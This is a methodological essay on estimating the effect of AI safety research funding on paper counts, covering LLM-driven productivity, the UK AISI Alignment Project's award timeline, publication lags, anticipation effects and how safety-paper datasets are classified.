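The same problem arises when analysts study grants through published papers. An analyst without award records might date a researcher's funding from the first paper that thanks the funder. If the researcher publishes two papers a year on average and thanks the funder in a random half of them, the year before the first acknowledgement averages one paper and later years average two, so the grant would seem to have doubled output. Using the award date from the funder's records avoids this.

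### What survived the critique

The original team replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. Their detector had flagged 14.7% of papers, about half the rate in the p = 0.3 example. At 14.7%, the Poisson formula gives 0.16 on the log scale, or a 17% increase.

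They also dispute what the placebos show. If language models make authors post more papers, even a random flag will tend to land in the months after adoption, because authors have more papers in those months. The placebo would then pick up part of the true effect. They found that real adopters were over-represented among the placebo "adopters" by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. When they compared their detector with random flags set to the same rate, the detector's effect was still 0.12 higher, or 0.18 higher with a stricter threshold for flagging, which corresponds to 13% to 20% more papers.

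Several other designs gave positive results. One identified adopters by their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% to 25%, depending on the threshold. Because the flags and the output come from different periods, the thin month is not part of the calculation. But this is itself a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that the estimate may include any general rise in submissions between those years.

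Another design added future adopters of language models to the control group. They also have a flag-free month followed by unrestricted ones, so the artefact appears in both groups and cancels. The remaining difference was about 7%. Kusumegi and colleagues call this a lower bound, since the future adopters eventually benefit from the tools. It is a lower bound only with respect to the dating problem, because the true effect could be smaller if people adopt when their output is about to rise for other reasons.

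When they reran their designs on data from before ChatGPT, they found no comparable association, which supports their results. The test is somewhat weaker than it looks because the detector flags fewer papers from those years, so any remaining flaw that grows with the flag rate would also be smaller. Renault and colleagues made the same point about their own test.

A range of 7% to 25% seems a fair summary of the association on arXiv up to mid-2024, though the reply still doesn't claim that it is causal. The trend predicted 147 safety papers for 2024, so this range would mean 10 to 37 extra papers, and the original 36.2% would mean 53. These figures are probably too high because they assume that every author adopted the tools and that extra preprints turn into extra conference papers. Even so, the uncertainty about the tools' effect alone is about as large as a plausible loss of papers from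 FTX's collapse.

But the tools can't account for the whole acceleration. Raising even the highest of the four trends by 36.2% gives 270 papers in 2024, but the conferences accepted 370. Much of the rest may come from research on the new models themselves.

### Evidence with better dates

An outside event that changes who can use a tool avoids the dating problem. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares open-source programmers in Italy with similar programmers elsewhere and reports that output fell by 6.4% during the ban, then returned to its earlier level. A regulator set these dates, so they could not have depended on a programmer's own output. The evidence is indirect for alignment research because it concerns software rather than papers, and determined users could have got round the ban.

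Experimental alignment work depends heavily on coding, so studies of writing alone may miss part of the benefit of language models. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) reports higher output among social and behavioural scientists who used AI for writing, in both coding-heavy and prose-heavy fields. By 2025 the gains were larger in the coding-heavy fields, but the comparison doesn't show which task the tools had sped up.

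Kusumegi and colleagues also cite an independent study of a single journal, whose editors could see every submission, including the rejected ones. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release and that AI-written manuscripts account for nearly all of the increase. But the paper describes comparing January 2022–November 2023 with January 2024–November 2025. If the 42% comes from this comparison, its baseline includes almost a year in which some authors were already using ChatGPT.

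The increase in AI-written manuscripts also overstates the growth in total manuscripts, because submissions with little or no AI writing fell over the same period. Some authors presumably used AI on papers they would have submitted anyway. A count of AI-written alignment papers would have the same problem.

### The tools also affect who gets funded

So far, language models have changed output without changing the grants. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied both output and grants, using data from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. They had confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones, and the public abstracts of all awards from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how much of each text a language model had modified and compared each investigator's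 proposals with one another.

At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a funding probability about 4 percentage points higher. Among funded projects, the same increase was associated with about 5% more publications, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. At the National Science Foundation, AI use had no detectable association with either outcome. The publication figures cover only the first year or two after each award, and the authors treat all these results as correlations.

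If the NIH pattern reflects a real effect, comparing grantees with everyone else would credit grants with some output that was due to the tools. Researchers who used the tools would be more likely to receive grants and would also publish more papers, with or without the money. The National Science Foundation result is a reason not to assume that every funder's selection works this way. Alignment funders may well resemble neither agency, and no comparable figures exist for them.

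The same study found that proposals with more AI-written text were closer in content to projects the agency had recently funded. Among awards, the difference was about 4 to 5 percentile points. A similar shift could affect alignment research even if the number of papers stayed the same. A funder might get more applications in established areas and fewer unusual ones, and attribute the resulting change in its portfolio to its own priorities.

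### Later models and automated researchers

The largest effects of language models on research output may come years after ChatGPT's launch. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted 230,322 submissions to arXiv in the first eight months of 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. Listings in mathematics rose by 33.5%.

One study tested whether mathematics had changed more than other fields by comparing it with a weighted mix of other arXiv categories that had tracked it closely since 2018. The gap between the two stayed within 2% in every year from 2022 to 2025, then reached 11.9% in 2026. There was no comparable break after ChatGPT. The study suggests that newer models crossed a threshold of usefulness for mathematical work, or that researchers needed several years to learn how to use them.

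Nee and colleagues say that their method identifies the unusual rise but not how much of it AI caused, so the 11.9% is not a measure of AI's effect on mathematics. Researchers in the comparison fields use language models too, so the calculation removes any increase that all fields share. Some of what remains may have other causes.

The overall rise matters more for the UK's Alignment Project, which made awards in the same period. If its grantees posted 100 preprints in early 2025 and 127 in early 2026, they would only have kept pace with arXiv as a whole. Part of arXiv's growth comes from new authors, so submissions per author is a fairer benchmark for a fixed group of grantees. In mathematics, submissions rose 33.6% and the number of active authors rose 17.2%, so submissions per author rose about 14%. Some authors increased their output far more, and the number with at least ten submissions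 in eight months rose from 107 to 289.

AI agents could increase this effect. AI companies, including Anthropic, have begun to experiment with automated researchers that work on alignment problems. These agents can propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment and decide what to try next, with a person checking the work at intervals or only at the end.

The abilities of such agents are much better documented than their contribution to the literature. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review. They caution that neither a demonstration of capability nor a lower cost of producing papers proves that submissions have risen as a result. The First Proof project, a demonstration described by Nee and colleagues, gave four AI systems ten unseen mathematical research problems.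 Experts passed at least one submitted solution for seven of the problems. This impressive result doesn't measure how many papers mathematicians wrote because of such systems.

Agents are most useful where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program or verifying a formal proof. Some alignment problems can be checked this way, such as raising a detector's score on a fixed test. Expert judgement is still needed to decide whether the test helps predict how a more capable model would behave. Automation might therefore increase the number of alignment papers well before it speeds up the parts of the field that are hardest to check, which would make the number of papers a worse measure of progress.

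Automated research would also undermine headcount as a baseline, because it assumes constant output per person. If ten people publish 20 papers a year and agents allow them to publish 30, the baseline would still be 20. AI companies may increase their output earlier than grantees, because they can use their own models before release. But their published output may barely change if they keep the results to themselves.

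### When a grant pays for access to a model

The decomposition at the start of this reference subtracts growth that would have happened anyway. That is still correct, but with new models, the effect of a grant is not necessarily a fixed quantity and can depend on what the field could have done without it.

In the simplest case, a grant pays for salaries. If it adds two people to the group of ten, and each person publishes two papers a year, it adds 4 papers a year. Once agents have raised output to three papers per person, the same grant adds 6. The grant multiplies output by 1.2 and the agents multiply it by 1.5, so together they multiply it by 1.8. These effects become additive when output is measured on a log scale.

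A grant for computing power or model access might not follow this rule. If an experiment is possible only with a frontier model, either the grant or the model may be nearly useless without the other. In the hypothetical field below, a grant pays for access to the most capable models and the hardware to run experiments on them.

| Papers per year | No new model | New model released |
| --- | --- | --- |
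| No grant | 100 | 130 |
| Grant for access and computing power | 104 | 150 |

The grant adds 4 papers without a new model and 20 with one. The model's release adds 30 papers without the grant and 46 with it. The separate effects add up to 34 papers, but output rises by 50 when both arrive. The other 16 papers need both the grant and the model, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide them between the two.

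A funder who wants to know whether the grant was worthwhile, given that the model did come out, should use the 20, while a forecaster who expects the next grant to arrive in a year without an important release should use something closer to 4. Splitting the 16 papers equally would credit the grant with 12, which is the wrong figure for both purposes. Someone who sees only the field's history has the 100 and the 150, but no data for the other two cells.

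New models can also make a grant less valuable. Money for a research engineer buys less additional output once a cheap coding agent can do much of the engineer's work. A grant for access to a restricted model loses most of its purpose when a company releases an equally capable one with open weights. A 2023 estimate of papers per dollar could therefore be too low for some kinds of grants in 2026 and too high for others.

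Some companies, such as those behind the AI Safety Fund, both fund research and release the models that researchers study. Commercial success gave these companies more money for grants and gave outside researchers more reason to study their models. Some of any correlation between such grants and later papers would therefore exist even if the grants had no effect.

Early access can also make papers appear sooner without increasing the eventual total. Suppose a company lets ten funded groups study a model six months before everyone else, and they publish 15 papers on it. If other researchers would have made the same findings soon after the public release, a comparison that ended on the release date would count all 15 papers as additional, while one that ran for another two years might count none.

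## When should the effect of a grant become visible?

A grant, like early access to a model, can change when papers appear without changing how many there are. The FTX Future Fund collapsed on an exact date, but a new grant programme reaches researchers in steps, sometimes over several years, so an analyst has to pick one step as the line between before and after. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough of the timetable for its Alignment Project to show how much this choice matters.

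### Six dates for one grant

UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) dates the launch to 30 July 2025 and puts the fund at over £15 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set deadlines of 10 September for expressions of interest and 15 October for full applications from shortlisted applicants. AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November. It announced the 60 awards on 20 February 2026, about three months after the end of that period, though some applicants may have heard earlier.

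In between, the fund nearly doubled. By early December Irving was publicly looking for more donors, because his team had about 100 very promising applications and was £13–17 million short of funding them. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a final total of £27 million, or £450,000 per project on average. So the size of this funding shock depended partly on how good the applications were. A field with many strong ideas attracts more money, and it would probably also have published more without the extra money.

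Under the guidance, successful applicants have up to two weeks to sign a funding agreement and should start work within two weeks of signing. AISI then pays monthly in arrears against progress reports, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. If the agreements went out on the day of the announcement and applicants took the full two weeks both to sign and to start, work started around 20 March and the first payment arrived around 20 April. Some partners fund projects themselves, and UK AISI's *How to apply* warns that other funders may set different terms. For example, Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers' projects are being funded by a programme of the research organisation CIFAR.

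A grant takes longer to show an effect if the project has to hire first. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), one applicant objected that a start within two weeks left no time to recruit anyone. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timelines and that it would consider later starts, such as March 2026. The table shows a hypothetical project that hires one researcher, who starts in September and finishes a paper in eight months.

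| Possible date of the shock | Alignment Project |
| --- | --- |
| Launch of the fund | 30 July 2025 |
| Announcement of the awards | 20 February 2026 |
| First payment | about 20 April 2026 |
| New researcher starts | September 2026 (assumed) |
| Preprint | May 2027 (assumed) |
| Conference paper | December 2027 (assumed) |

The first and last dates are more than two years apart. The award date is usually the best choice for measuring the effect on grantees, because the funder sets it and it comes before most of the spending. The payment date is a poor choice. When a funder pays in arrears, the research comes first, so an analyst using payment dates would see grantees at work a month before the "shock" and could mistake that for anticipation.

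The delay also depends on what the grant provides. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the project offered £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services alongside its cash grants. A group with finished code can use credits within days, but salary funding produces no research until someone fills the post.

### Papers that arrive after the money has gone

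Conference calendars add a further delay. NeurIPS 2025 took submissions in May, sent decisions in September and met in December, so a paper accepted on its first submission entered a count of conference papers seven months later. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions. Rejected authors could submit to ICLR, whose deadline fell a few days after NeurIPS sent its decisions, and present in April 2026, eleven months after their first submission. Many authors post a preprint when they submit, so a dataset of preprints can include the same paper seven to eleven months earlier than a dataset of conference papers, and often in an earlier calendar year.

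A worked example shows what such delays do to a comparison. A grant programme raises the amount of research by 20 papers a year. Of the papers that come from one year's research, 20% appear in the same year, 50% in the next and 30% in the year after that. These percentages are invented, but any spread over several years gives a similar pattern. If Rₜ is the extra research done in year t, measured by the papers that will eventually come from it, then

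extra papers visible in year t = 0.2·Rₜ + 0.5·Rₜ₋₁ + 0.3·Rₜ₋₂

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent funding: extra research | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Permanent funding: visible papers | 4 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Two-year grant: extra research | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-year grant: visible papers | 4 | 14 | 16 | 6 |

With permanent funding, the visible gain is 4 papers in the first year, 14 in the second and 20 a year from the third year on. An evaluation after one year would understate the effect fivefold. If the programme costs £1 million a year, each extra paper would seem to cost £250,000 when it actually costs £50,000.

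The two-year grant is closer to those of the Alignment Project, which recommends projects of 6 to 24 months. Its visible output is highest in the third year, after the funding ends. A comparison of the two funded years with the year after them would show output rising when the funding stopped.

The effect of losing funding takes just as long to appear. If the Future Fund had been paying for 20 papers a year, its collapse in November 2022 would have removed only about 4 of them from the 2023 count and 14 from the 2024 count. The four trends in the earlier table differed by up to 48 papers for 2023, so a loss of 4 would not have been detectable.

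When funding grows quickly, the delay makes each year's grants look less productive than they are. If funding and the research it pays for double each year, as Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding commitments roughly did between 2024 and 2025, the papers visible in any year are 0.2 + 0.5/2 + 0.3/4 = 52.5% of what that year's research will eventually yield. A funder who divided each year's papers by the same year's grants would conclude that grants were about half as productive as they were.

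### Effects that appear too soon

An analyst can also credit a grant with papers that it could not have caused. ICLR 2026 closed to submissions in September 2025 and ICML 2026 in January 2026, both before AISI announced its awards. Alignment Project money therefore contributed almost nothing to the 999 safety papers at those two conferences. But a comparison of calendar years that dated the shock to the launch would count all of them as output after the shock. NeurIPS in December 2026 is the first of the three conferences that could include funded work, and its May deadline came less than two months after the earliest likely start of the projects.

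Selection makes apparent early effects more likely. AISI judged expressions of interest partly on feasibility and the team's track record, which favours groups that already have something working. It also encouraged unsuccessful applicants to its earlier systemic safety and Challenge Fund programmes to submit those projects to the Alignment Project, so some of the research ideas were older than the new programme. A group that normally has one paper close to completion might apply when it has three. All three would then come out within months of the award, and output would appear to jump.

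I would treat a sharp rise in output in the first three months after an award as evidence that the funder selected well rather than that the grant worked quickly. One exception is a grantee with a nearly finished paper who may need only a last set of expensive experiments, which computing credits would pay for at once. The grant did then affect the paper, although it may only have made it appear sooner.

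### What applicants do while they wait

The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded fewer than one in ten. The call for proposals could still have changed what all the applicants worked on.

First, the call for proposals gave people outside the field a reason to redirect their research. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists questions by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and invites proposals from anyone who sees a connection with their own work. An economist who studies incentives might spend a month in the autumn of 2025 thinking about AI systems for the first time. If one in ten of the 740 unsuccessful applications led to a paper anyway, that would be 74 papers, compared with 120 if the 60 funded projects produced two each. The call alone would then have led to more than half as many papers as the grants.

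Those 74 papers are an effect of the programme but not of the money that grantees received, so whether to count them depends on which effect the analyst is measuring. If the "after" period begins when the grants are awarded, any of these papers that appeared earlier go into the baseline and make the grants seem less effective.

Writing proposals takes time away from research. If each expression of interest took one person-week and each of the 101 full applications took another two, applicants spent about 1,000 person-weeks, or more than 20 working years. Much of that time probably came from mathematicians, economists and others who would not have been writing safety papers, so the effect on the paper count could be small.

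The application form may also have led some applicants to post papers earlier than they otherwise would have. Applicants were asked to list up to five relevant earlier outputs, which could include preprints. The six weeks between launch and deadline were too short for a new project but long enough to tidy up a draft and post it. Any preprints that applicants rushed out in August 2025 would raise the baseline for the summer and lower the count for the autumn.

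Other projects would have waited for the funding decision, because AISI wanted novel proposals and an applicant who finished early would have been asking for money to do work that was already done. Someone who put a project aside in September, expecting an answer in November, may have waited until February. Delays like this lower the baseline, which inflates the grant's apparent effect.

Hiring in anticipation of a grant has the opposite effect, because the extra output starts before the award. People are more likely to take that risk when their odds are good. With 60 awards, the chance of success was about 7.5% for an application in September and about 59% for one that reached the shortlist. A well-resourced department might hire a postdoctoral researcher at 59%, but hardly anyone would at 7.5%. Nobody knew these odds at the time, because AISI had set no quotas and had run no earlier round.

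### Reading a change before the award

Analysts can see that output rose or fell before the award but not these decisions, so their estimate of the grant's effect depends on how they explain the change.

Ashenfelter's dip, the drop in trainees' earnings before they enrol, is the classic case of a fall before an intervention. Orley Ashenfelter reported it in *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings* (1978), for people who entered US government training in 1964. People often sign up for training because they have lost work, and some of them would have found new work anyway.

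A research group can have a similar dip. It might publish 10 papers in an ordinary year, 7 in the year before a grant and 11 in the year after. In a before-and-after comparison, the grant appears to add 4 papers, whatever caused the bad year.

| Cause of the bad year | Without the grant: year before, year after | Grant's effect over both years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad luck | 7, 10 | +1 |
| A lasting setback, such as losing a senior researcher | 7, 7 | +4 |
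| The group held work back for the grant | 10, 10 | −2 |

In the last row, the group published 18 papers over the two years and would have published 20 without the grant. The comparison is right only if the setback was lasting. Staff records and project plans might show which of the three explanations is true, but a longer record of the group's output would show only that 10 is normal.

A rise before the award is just as hard to interpret. Economists usually take it as a warning that the funded group was already on a different path. In *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation* (2015), Anup Malani and Julian Reif point out that it is also what one would expect from people who plan ahead. In a simple version of the idea, output depends on the money people have now and the money they expect next:

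Yₜ = Bₜ + β·Dₜ + α·Eₜ(Dₜ₊₁)

Bₜ is output with no grant and none expected, and Dₜ is 1 when the grant is in place and 0 otherwise. Eₜ(Dₜ₊₁) is the probability people assign in period t to having the grant in the next period. β is the effect of having the grant, and α is the effect of expecting it, which is positive if people hire early and negative if they hold work back.

α matters when, for example, a group publishes 100 papers a year for several years, then 104, then 110 in the year the grant arrives. Ignoring the early rise gives an effect of 110 − 104 = 6. Treating the rise as the start of a trend that would have continued to 108 gives an effect of 2. If the extra 4 papers came from expecting the grant, the group would have stayed at 100 without it, and the effect is 10. The largest estimate is five times the smallest, although all three use the same publication counts.

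Malani and Reif used real data to study how US tort reforms, which change the rules for injury lawsuits, affected the number of doctors. The estimated effect doubled when they allowed for anticipation of the reforms.

Anticipation is a convenient explanation for a funder because it credits the grant with a rise that came too early for the money to have caused it. The explanation works only if people knew about the grant before the rise and had something to gain by acting early. Few people outside AISI and its partners could have known about the Alignment Project before 30 July 2025, so a rise in the spring of 2025 must have another cause. A gain from acting early is plausible for hiring, but much less so for buying computing time.

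### The second round that did not open

When the UK government announced the first awards in February 2026, it said a second round was due to open that summer, and AISI repeated this on its website. AISI's guidance already allowed unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals and reapply, so several hundred research teams had a reason to wait for the second round.

By August the notice had changed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes. Several people behind the project had left by then or were about to. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and would start an alignment nonprofit. Two members of AISI's alignment team co-founded it with him. It launched as Sequent and was later renamed Resolution. None of this establishes why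 AISI dropped the second round.

In the notation above, D stayed at 0 for everyone waiting for the second round, while E rose in February and fell again by August, so any change in their output came from expectation alone. A database of grants would not show this, because no money was paid out. If the waiting teams gave up and went ahead with other funding in the autumn, their papers would appear in 2027, at about the same time as papers from the first round's grantees. A before-and-after comparison would count both sets of papers as effects of the first round.

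Almost nobody expected the Future Fund to end in November 2022, so research output before then contains no response to the loss. That removes one source of error. But many researchers had been expecting money from the fund, and some had made plans around grants that never arrived. If those plans had already raised output in 2022, the baseline was too high, and part of any later fall was the end of a temporary rise.

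The next funding shock may be the most widely anticipated so far. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a new wave of money for AI safety depends on AI companies going public. Organisations are already planning to grow. Resolution, for example, hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders warn that a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the things slowing the use of funding, and that their own hiring may make this worse. If they are right, the next wave of money will take longer to produce papers than earlier waves did.

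Funders can also act early. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient Giving is speeding up its global health spending because it expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years and wants to create projects that later donors can expand. If a funder did this in alignment research, part of the growth would start before the larger sums arrived, and the baseline for measuring the effect of those sums would already include that growth.

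### What the remedies cost

Analysts usually look for these problems with an event-time plot. They set month 0 to each grantee's award month and plot average output in each month before and after. A dip or rise before month 0 suggests selection or anticipation, and a slow climb afterward suggests publication lag.

The plot works best when grantees receive awards at different times, because the release of a new language model then falls in month 3 for one group and month 15 for another. AISI announced all 60 awards on one day, so month 3 is the same calendar month for every project, and anything else that happened that month looks like an effect of the grant. Start dates vary, but applicants asked for late starts when they needed time to hire, so early and late starters probably differ in other ways.

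The other difficulty is that the counts are small. If the 60 projects each published two papers a year, there would be 120 papers a year to plot. The table gives the approximate 95% range for chance variation in a single count, assuming that papers arrive independently.

| Length of each period | Expected papers | Chance variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 120 | ±18% |
| Quarter | 30 | ±36% |
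| Month | 10 | ±62% |

A grant that raised output by 20% would be barely noticeable in a yearly count and undetectable in a quarterly one. But a yearly count is too coarse to show whether people held papers back during the three months between the planned decision date and the actual announcement.

Another remedy is to drop the months in which people knew about the programme but had no money from it. For the Alignment Project, the baseline would end on 30 July 2025 and the "after" period would begin on 20 February 2026. This removes rushed preprints and postponed projects from the baseline, but the postponed papers would still appear in the later period and count as gains.

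The gap also leaves nearly seven months for the field to grow. At the 2020–22 growth rate of 36% a year, output would rise by 19% in that time without any grants. At the 2024–25 rate, when the conference count doubled, it would rise by 48%. Yearly data leaves even more time for growth, because the window covers parts of both 2025 and 2026, and dropping both years means comparing 2024 with 2027.

An analyst can instead correct for the lag. In the worked example, 70% of the effect is visible in the second year, so dividing the observed 14 papers by 0.7 gives the correct answer of 20. Assuming 90% would give about 16, and assuming 50% would give 28. Better information on the lag would help a lot, and AISI will have some from the final reports that grantees must submit on their findings and deliverables. These reports could record when the work behind each paper began. But they will cover only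 funded projects, and grantees have an obvious interest in attributing good papers to the grant.

The simplest remedy is to wait until the papers have come out, but the field keeps growing in the meantime. Starting from 100 papers a year, growth of 36% a year raises annual output by 36 papers after one year, 85 after two and 152 after three. In the worked example, the visible effect of the grant in those years is 4, 14 and 20 papers, or 11%, 16% and 13% of the background growth. The grant is therefore easiest to see in the second year. Its full effect is visible by the third, but background growth has increased faster.

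## What does a count of papers capture?

Waiting for papers to come out helps only if they appear in a venue the analyst counts. The yearly series used so far covers three machine-learning conferences, and plenty of alignment research never appears at them.

### Inside the conference dataset

The dataset covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted for their main programmes from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the AI safety class, which centres on frontier AI and misalignment. It then assigned each of those papers one of 17 topics.

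Safety papers are so rare that small error rates matter. The conferences accepted 4,998 papers in 2022, and the model labelled 48 of them as safety. Wrongly labelling 1% of the others would alone have produced about 50 safety labels, so the true error rate must be lower than 1%. In 2019 only 0.33% of papers got the safety label, so a constant error rate could hardly be much higher than that, and it would account for about 30 of the 370 safety papers in 2024. Such mistakes can't explain the 2024 jump unless they became more common, which is possible if ordinary machine-learning papers had started to mention chatbots and harmful outputs.

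The omissions are larger. The dataset leaves out workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where many alignment researchers publish informally. It also leaves out rejected papers, unless one of the conferences accepts them later.

The number of papers varies widely by topic. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 657 papers and alignment training has 457, together nearly half of the total. AI control, which looks for safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get around them, has 9. Model organisms, models that researchers train to have a harmful trait so that they can study it, have 5, and AI welfare has 2. Some of these numbers are low because each paper is assigned only one topic. A paper that trains a deceptive model and then searches its internal computations for the deception could easily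 be counted under interpretability. Even so, a funder could double the world's research on model organisms without visibly changing the total.

### Other rules, other totals

*Whose Safety?* (2026) studies where research on AI safety and on racial harm appears. It counts safety papers by a different rule and in more venues, including three ethics conferences.

| Year | Three conferences | Share of accepted papers | *Whose Safety?* | Share of accepted papers |
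| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The shares are close, and both counts grew by a factor of about 3.6 or 3.7 from 2023 to 2024, so the jump is less likely to be a quirk of one classifier, though the two datasets probably contain many of the same papers. The number of additional papers differs much more, at 269 in one dataset and 420 in the other. Dividing a grant budget by the additional papers would give a cost per paper 56% higher with the smaller dataset.

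A broader definition gives a much larger count and a very different growth rate. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, tracks all English-language AI articles. Its definition of AI safety, in *How we define AI safety tools*, covers alignment as well as explainability, undesired bias and robustness to noisy data. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with a US author for 2019–2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference dataset has 585 for the same years. Over the period, the number of US articles in ETO's data grew by 66% and the number of Chinese articles by 365%, while the conference count grew 41-fold.

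ETO staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. The team then wrote simple labelling rules, kept those with a precision of at least 74%, and used them to train a classifier. Most of the rules relied on keywords or similar clues, and ETO gives publication year as an example of a clue. Such clues are sensible for finding safety articles, but if the year helps decide whether an article counts as safety, part of any trend over time comes from the classifier.

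Datasets built from citations have a different bias. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers and now has close to 4,000. Its maker added papers that cited at least three of those already included and that Anthropic's model Claude confidently judged to be about safety. The maker expects the largest gaps in 2020 and 2021, which would exaggerate growth since then. When a reader suggested Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, the maker found that two of the site's papers were missing. The database also had nothing from *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal.

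Human checking improves the classification of papers but doesn't resolve every case. In *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a study by the policy institute IAPS, people reviewed and corrected the categories that the language model GPT-4o had assigned. A reader still found that the study had missed interpretability papers from Google DeepMind, and the authors accepted that some papers have no clearly best category.

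### When the count moves and the research doesn't

Imperfect coverage would matter less if it stayed constant. It changes most easily when researchers describe the same work differently. A method presented in 2021 as a way to explain a classifier's decisions might be presented in 2025, with few changes, as a way to help people oversee advanced AI. In the conference dataset, that could put the later paper in the safety class instead of the explainability class.

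A little relabelling can substantially raise the count of safety papers. In 2024, 8,535 accepted papers fell outside the safety class. If 1% of them had included enough safety framing for the classifier to label them as safety papers, the count would have risen by 85, or 23%.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a language-model filter, to assemble 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched both kinds, so including the mixed papers raises the safety count by 21%. An ethics paper counts as mixed if it matches even one safety keyword.

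Growth that comes from relabelling is spurious even when the relabelling is honest. Some older papers on robustness may have been safety research all along, in which case the new label is accurate and the early counts were too low.

Researchers can also change where they publish. A group that used to post its findings on a forum might begin submitting to conferences because its new staff want academic careers. As conferences grow, they may also accept some papers that would once have appeared only at a workshop.

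Preprint datasets cover some disciplines better than others because posting habits differ. 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026) relays an estimate by *Nature*, which includes duplicates, that the most popular servers will receive more than 900,000 preprints in 2026, about twice as many as in 2022. In a survey from 2021–22, about 65% of physicists and astronomers planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, compared with under 10% of medical researchers. A programme that brings new disciplines into alignment research, as the UK's Alignment Project does, therefore changes the share of work that a preprint count captures.

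Archives also change their rules. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. 404 Media reported that arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of an old practice and said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. Such papers can still appear elsewhere. For example, the Stanford Digital Repository told Stanford authors that they could post them there.

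The timing complicates any evaluation of the Alignment Project. Suppose surveys and position papers had made up 10% of alignment preprints on arXiv, and all of them moved elsewhere. A comparison of output before the fund's launch in July 2025 with output after the awards in February 2026 would include the full 10% drop, so the grants would seem to have reduced output.

Gault (2026) reports that in January arXiv also began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. An academic email address had previously been enough. The rule affects the newcomers whom alignment funders hope to attract. In May, arXiv said it would impose one-year bans on people who submitted careless AI-generated work.

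On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap and attributes it to the rise in submissions from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The limit applies to the submitter rather than to every author, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns, which a researcher working alone can't do. Avasthi (2026) objects that the number of papers entering the record will now depend on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people do. That is a problem for anyone who uses arXiv to measure research, whatever the policy's merits. Coefficient Giving made its $352 million of commitments two months before the limit began, so any comparison of paper counts before and after those commitments will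 also span the start of the limit.

Finally, researchers can divide one set of results into several papers. Gault reports that arXiv complained about an increase in these "salami papers" and in thin, narrow papers. If the Alignment Project's 60 grantees each split two papers' worth of results into three papers, the count would rise from 120 to 180 with no new findings.

### An error that more data won't remove

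Suppose a field produces 100 papers a year both before and after a grant programme, and a dataset captures 40% of them before and 60% after. The dataset's annual count rises by 50%, from 40 to 60, even though the field's output has not changed.

In general, if C is the counted output, N the true output and s the share captured, then

log(C₂/C₁) = log(N₂/N₁) + log(s₂/s₁)

The comparison gives the left-hand side, but the funder wants to know about N. Funding can change s directly, so the last term may not average out over many grant programmes, as it would tend to if s varied only for reasons unrelated to funding.

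Applicants have an obvious reason to use a funder's vocabulary, and if they call a project alignment research in a proposal, they will probably call it that in the paper too. Grants can also pay for conference travel. People who post on forums have a reason to write formal papers if a funder asks for a publication record, and to write more of them if it asks for deliverables.

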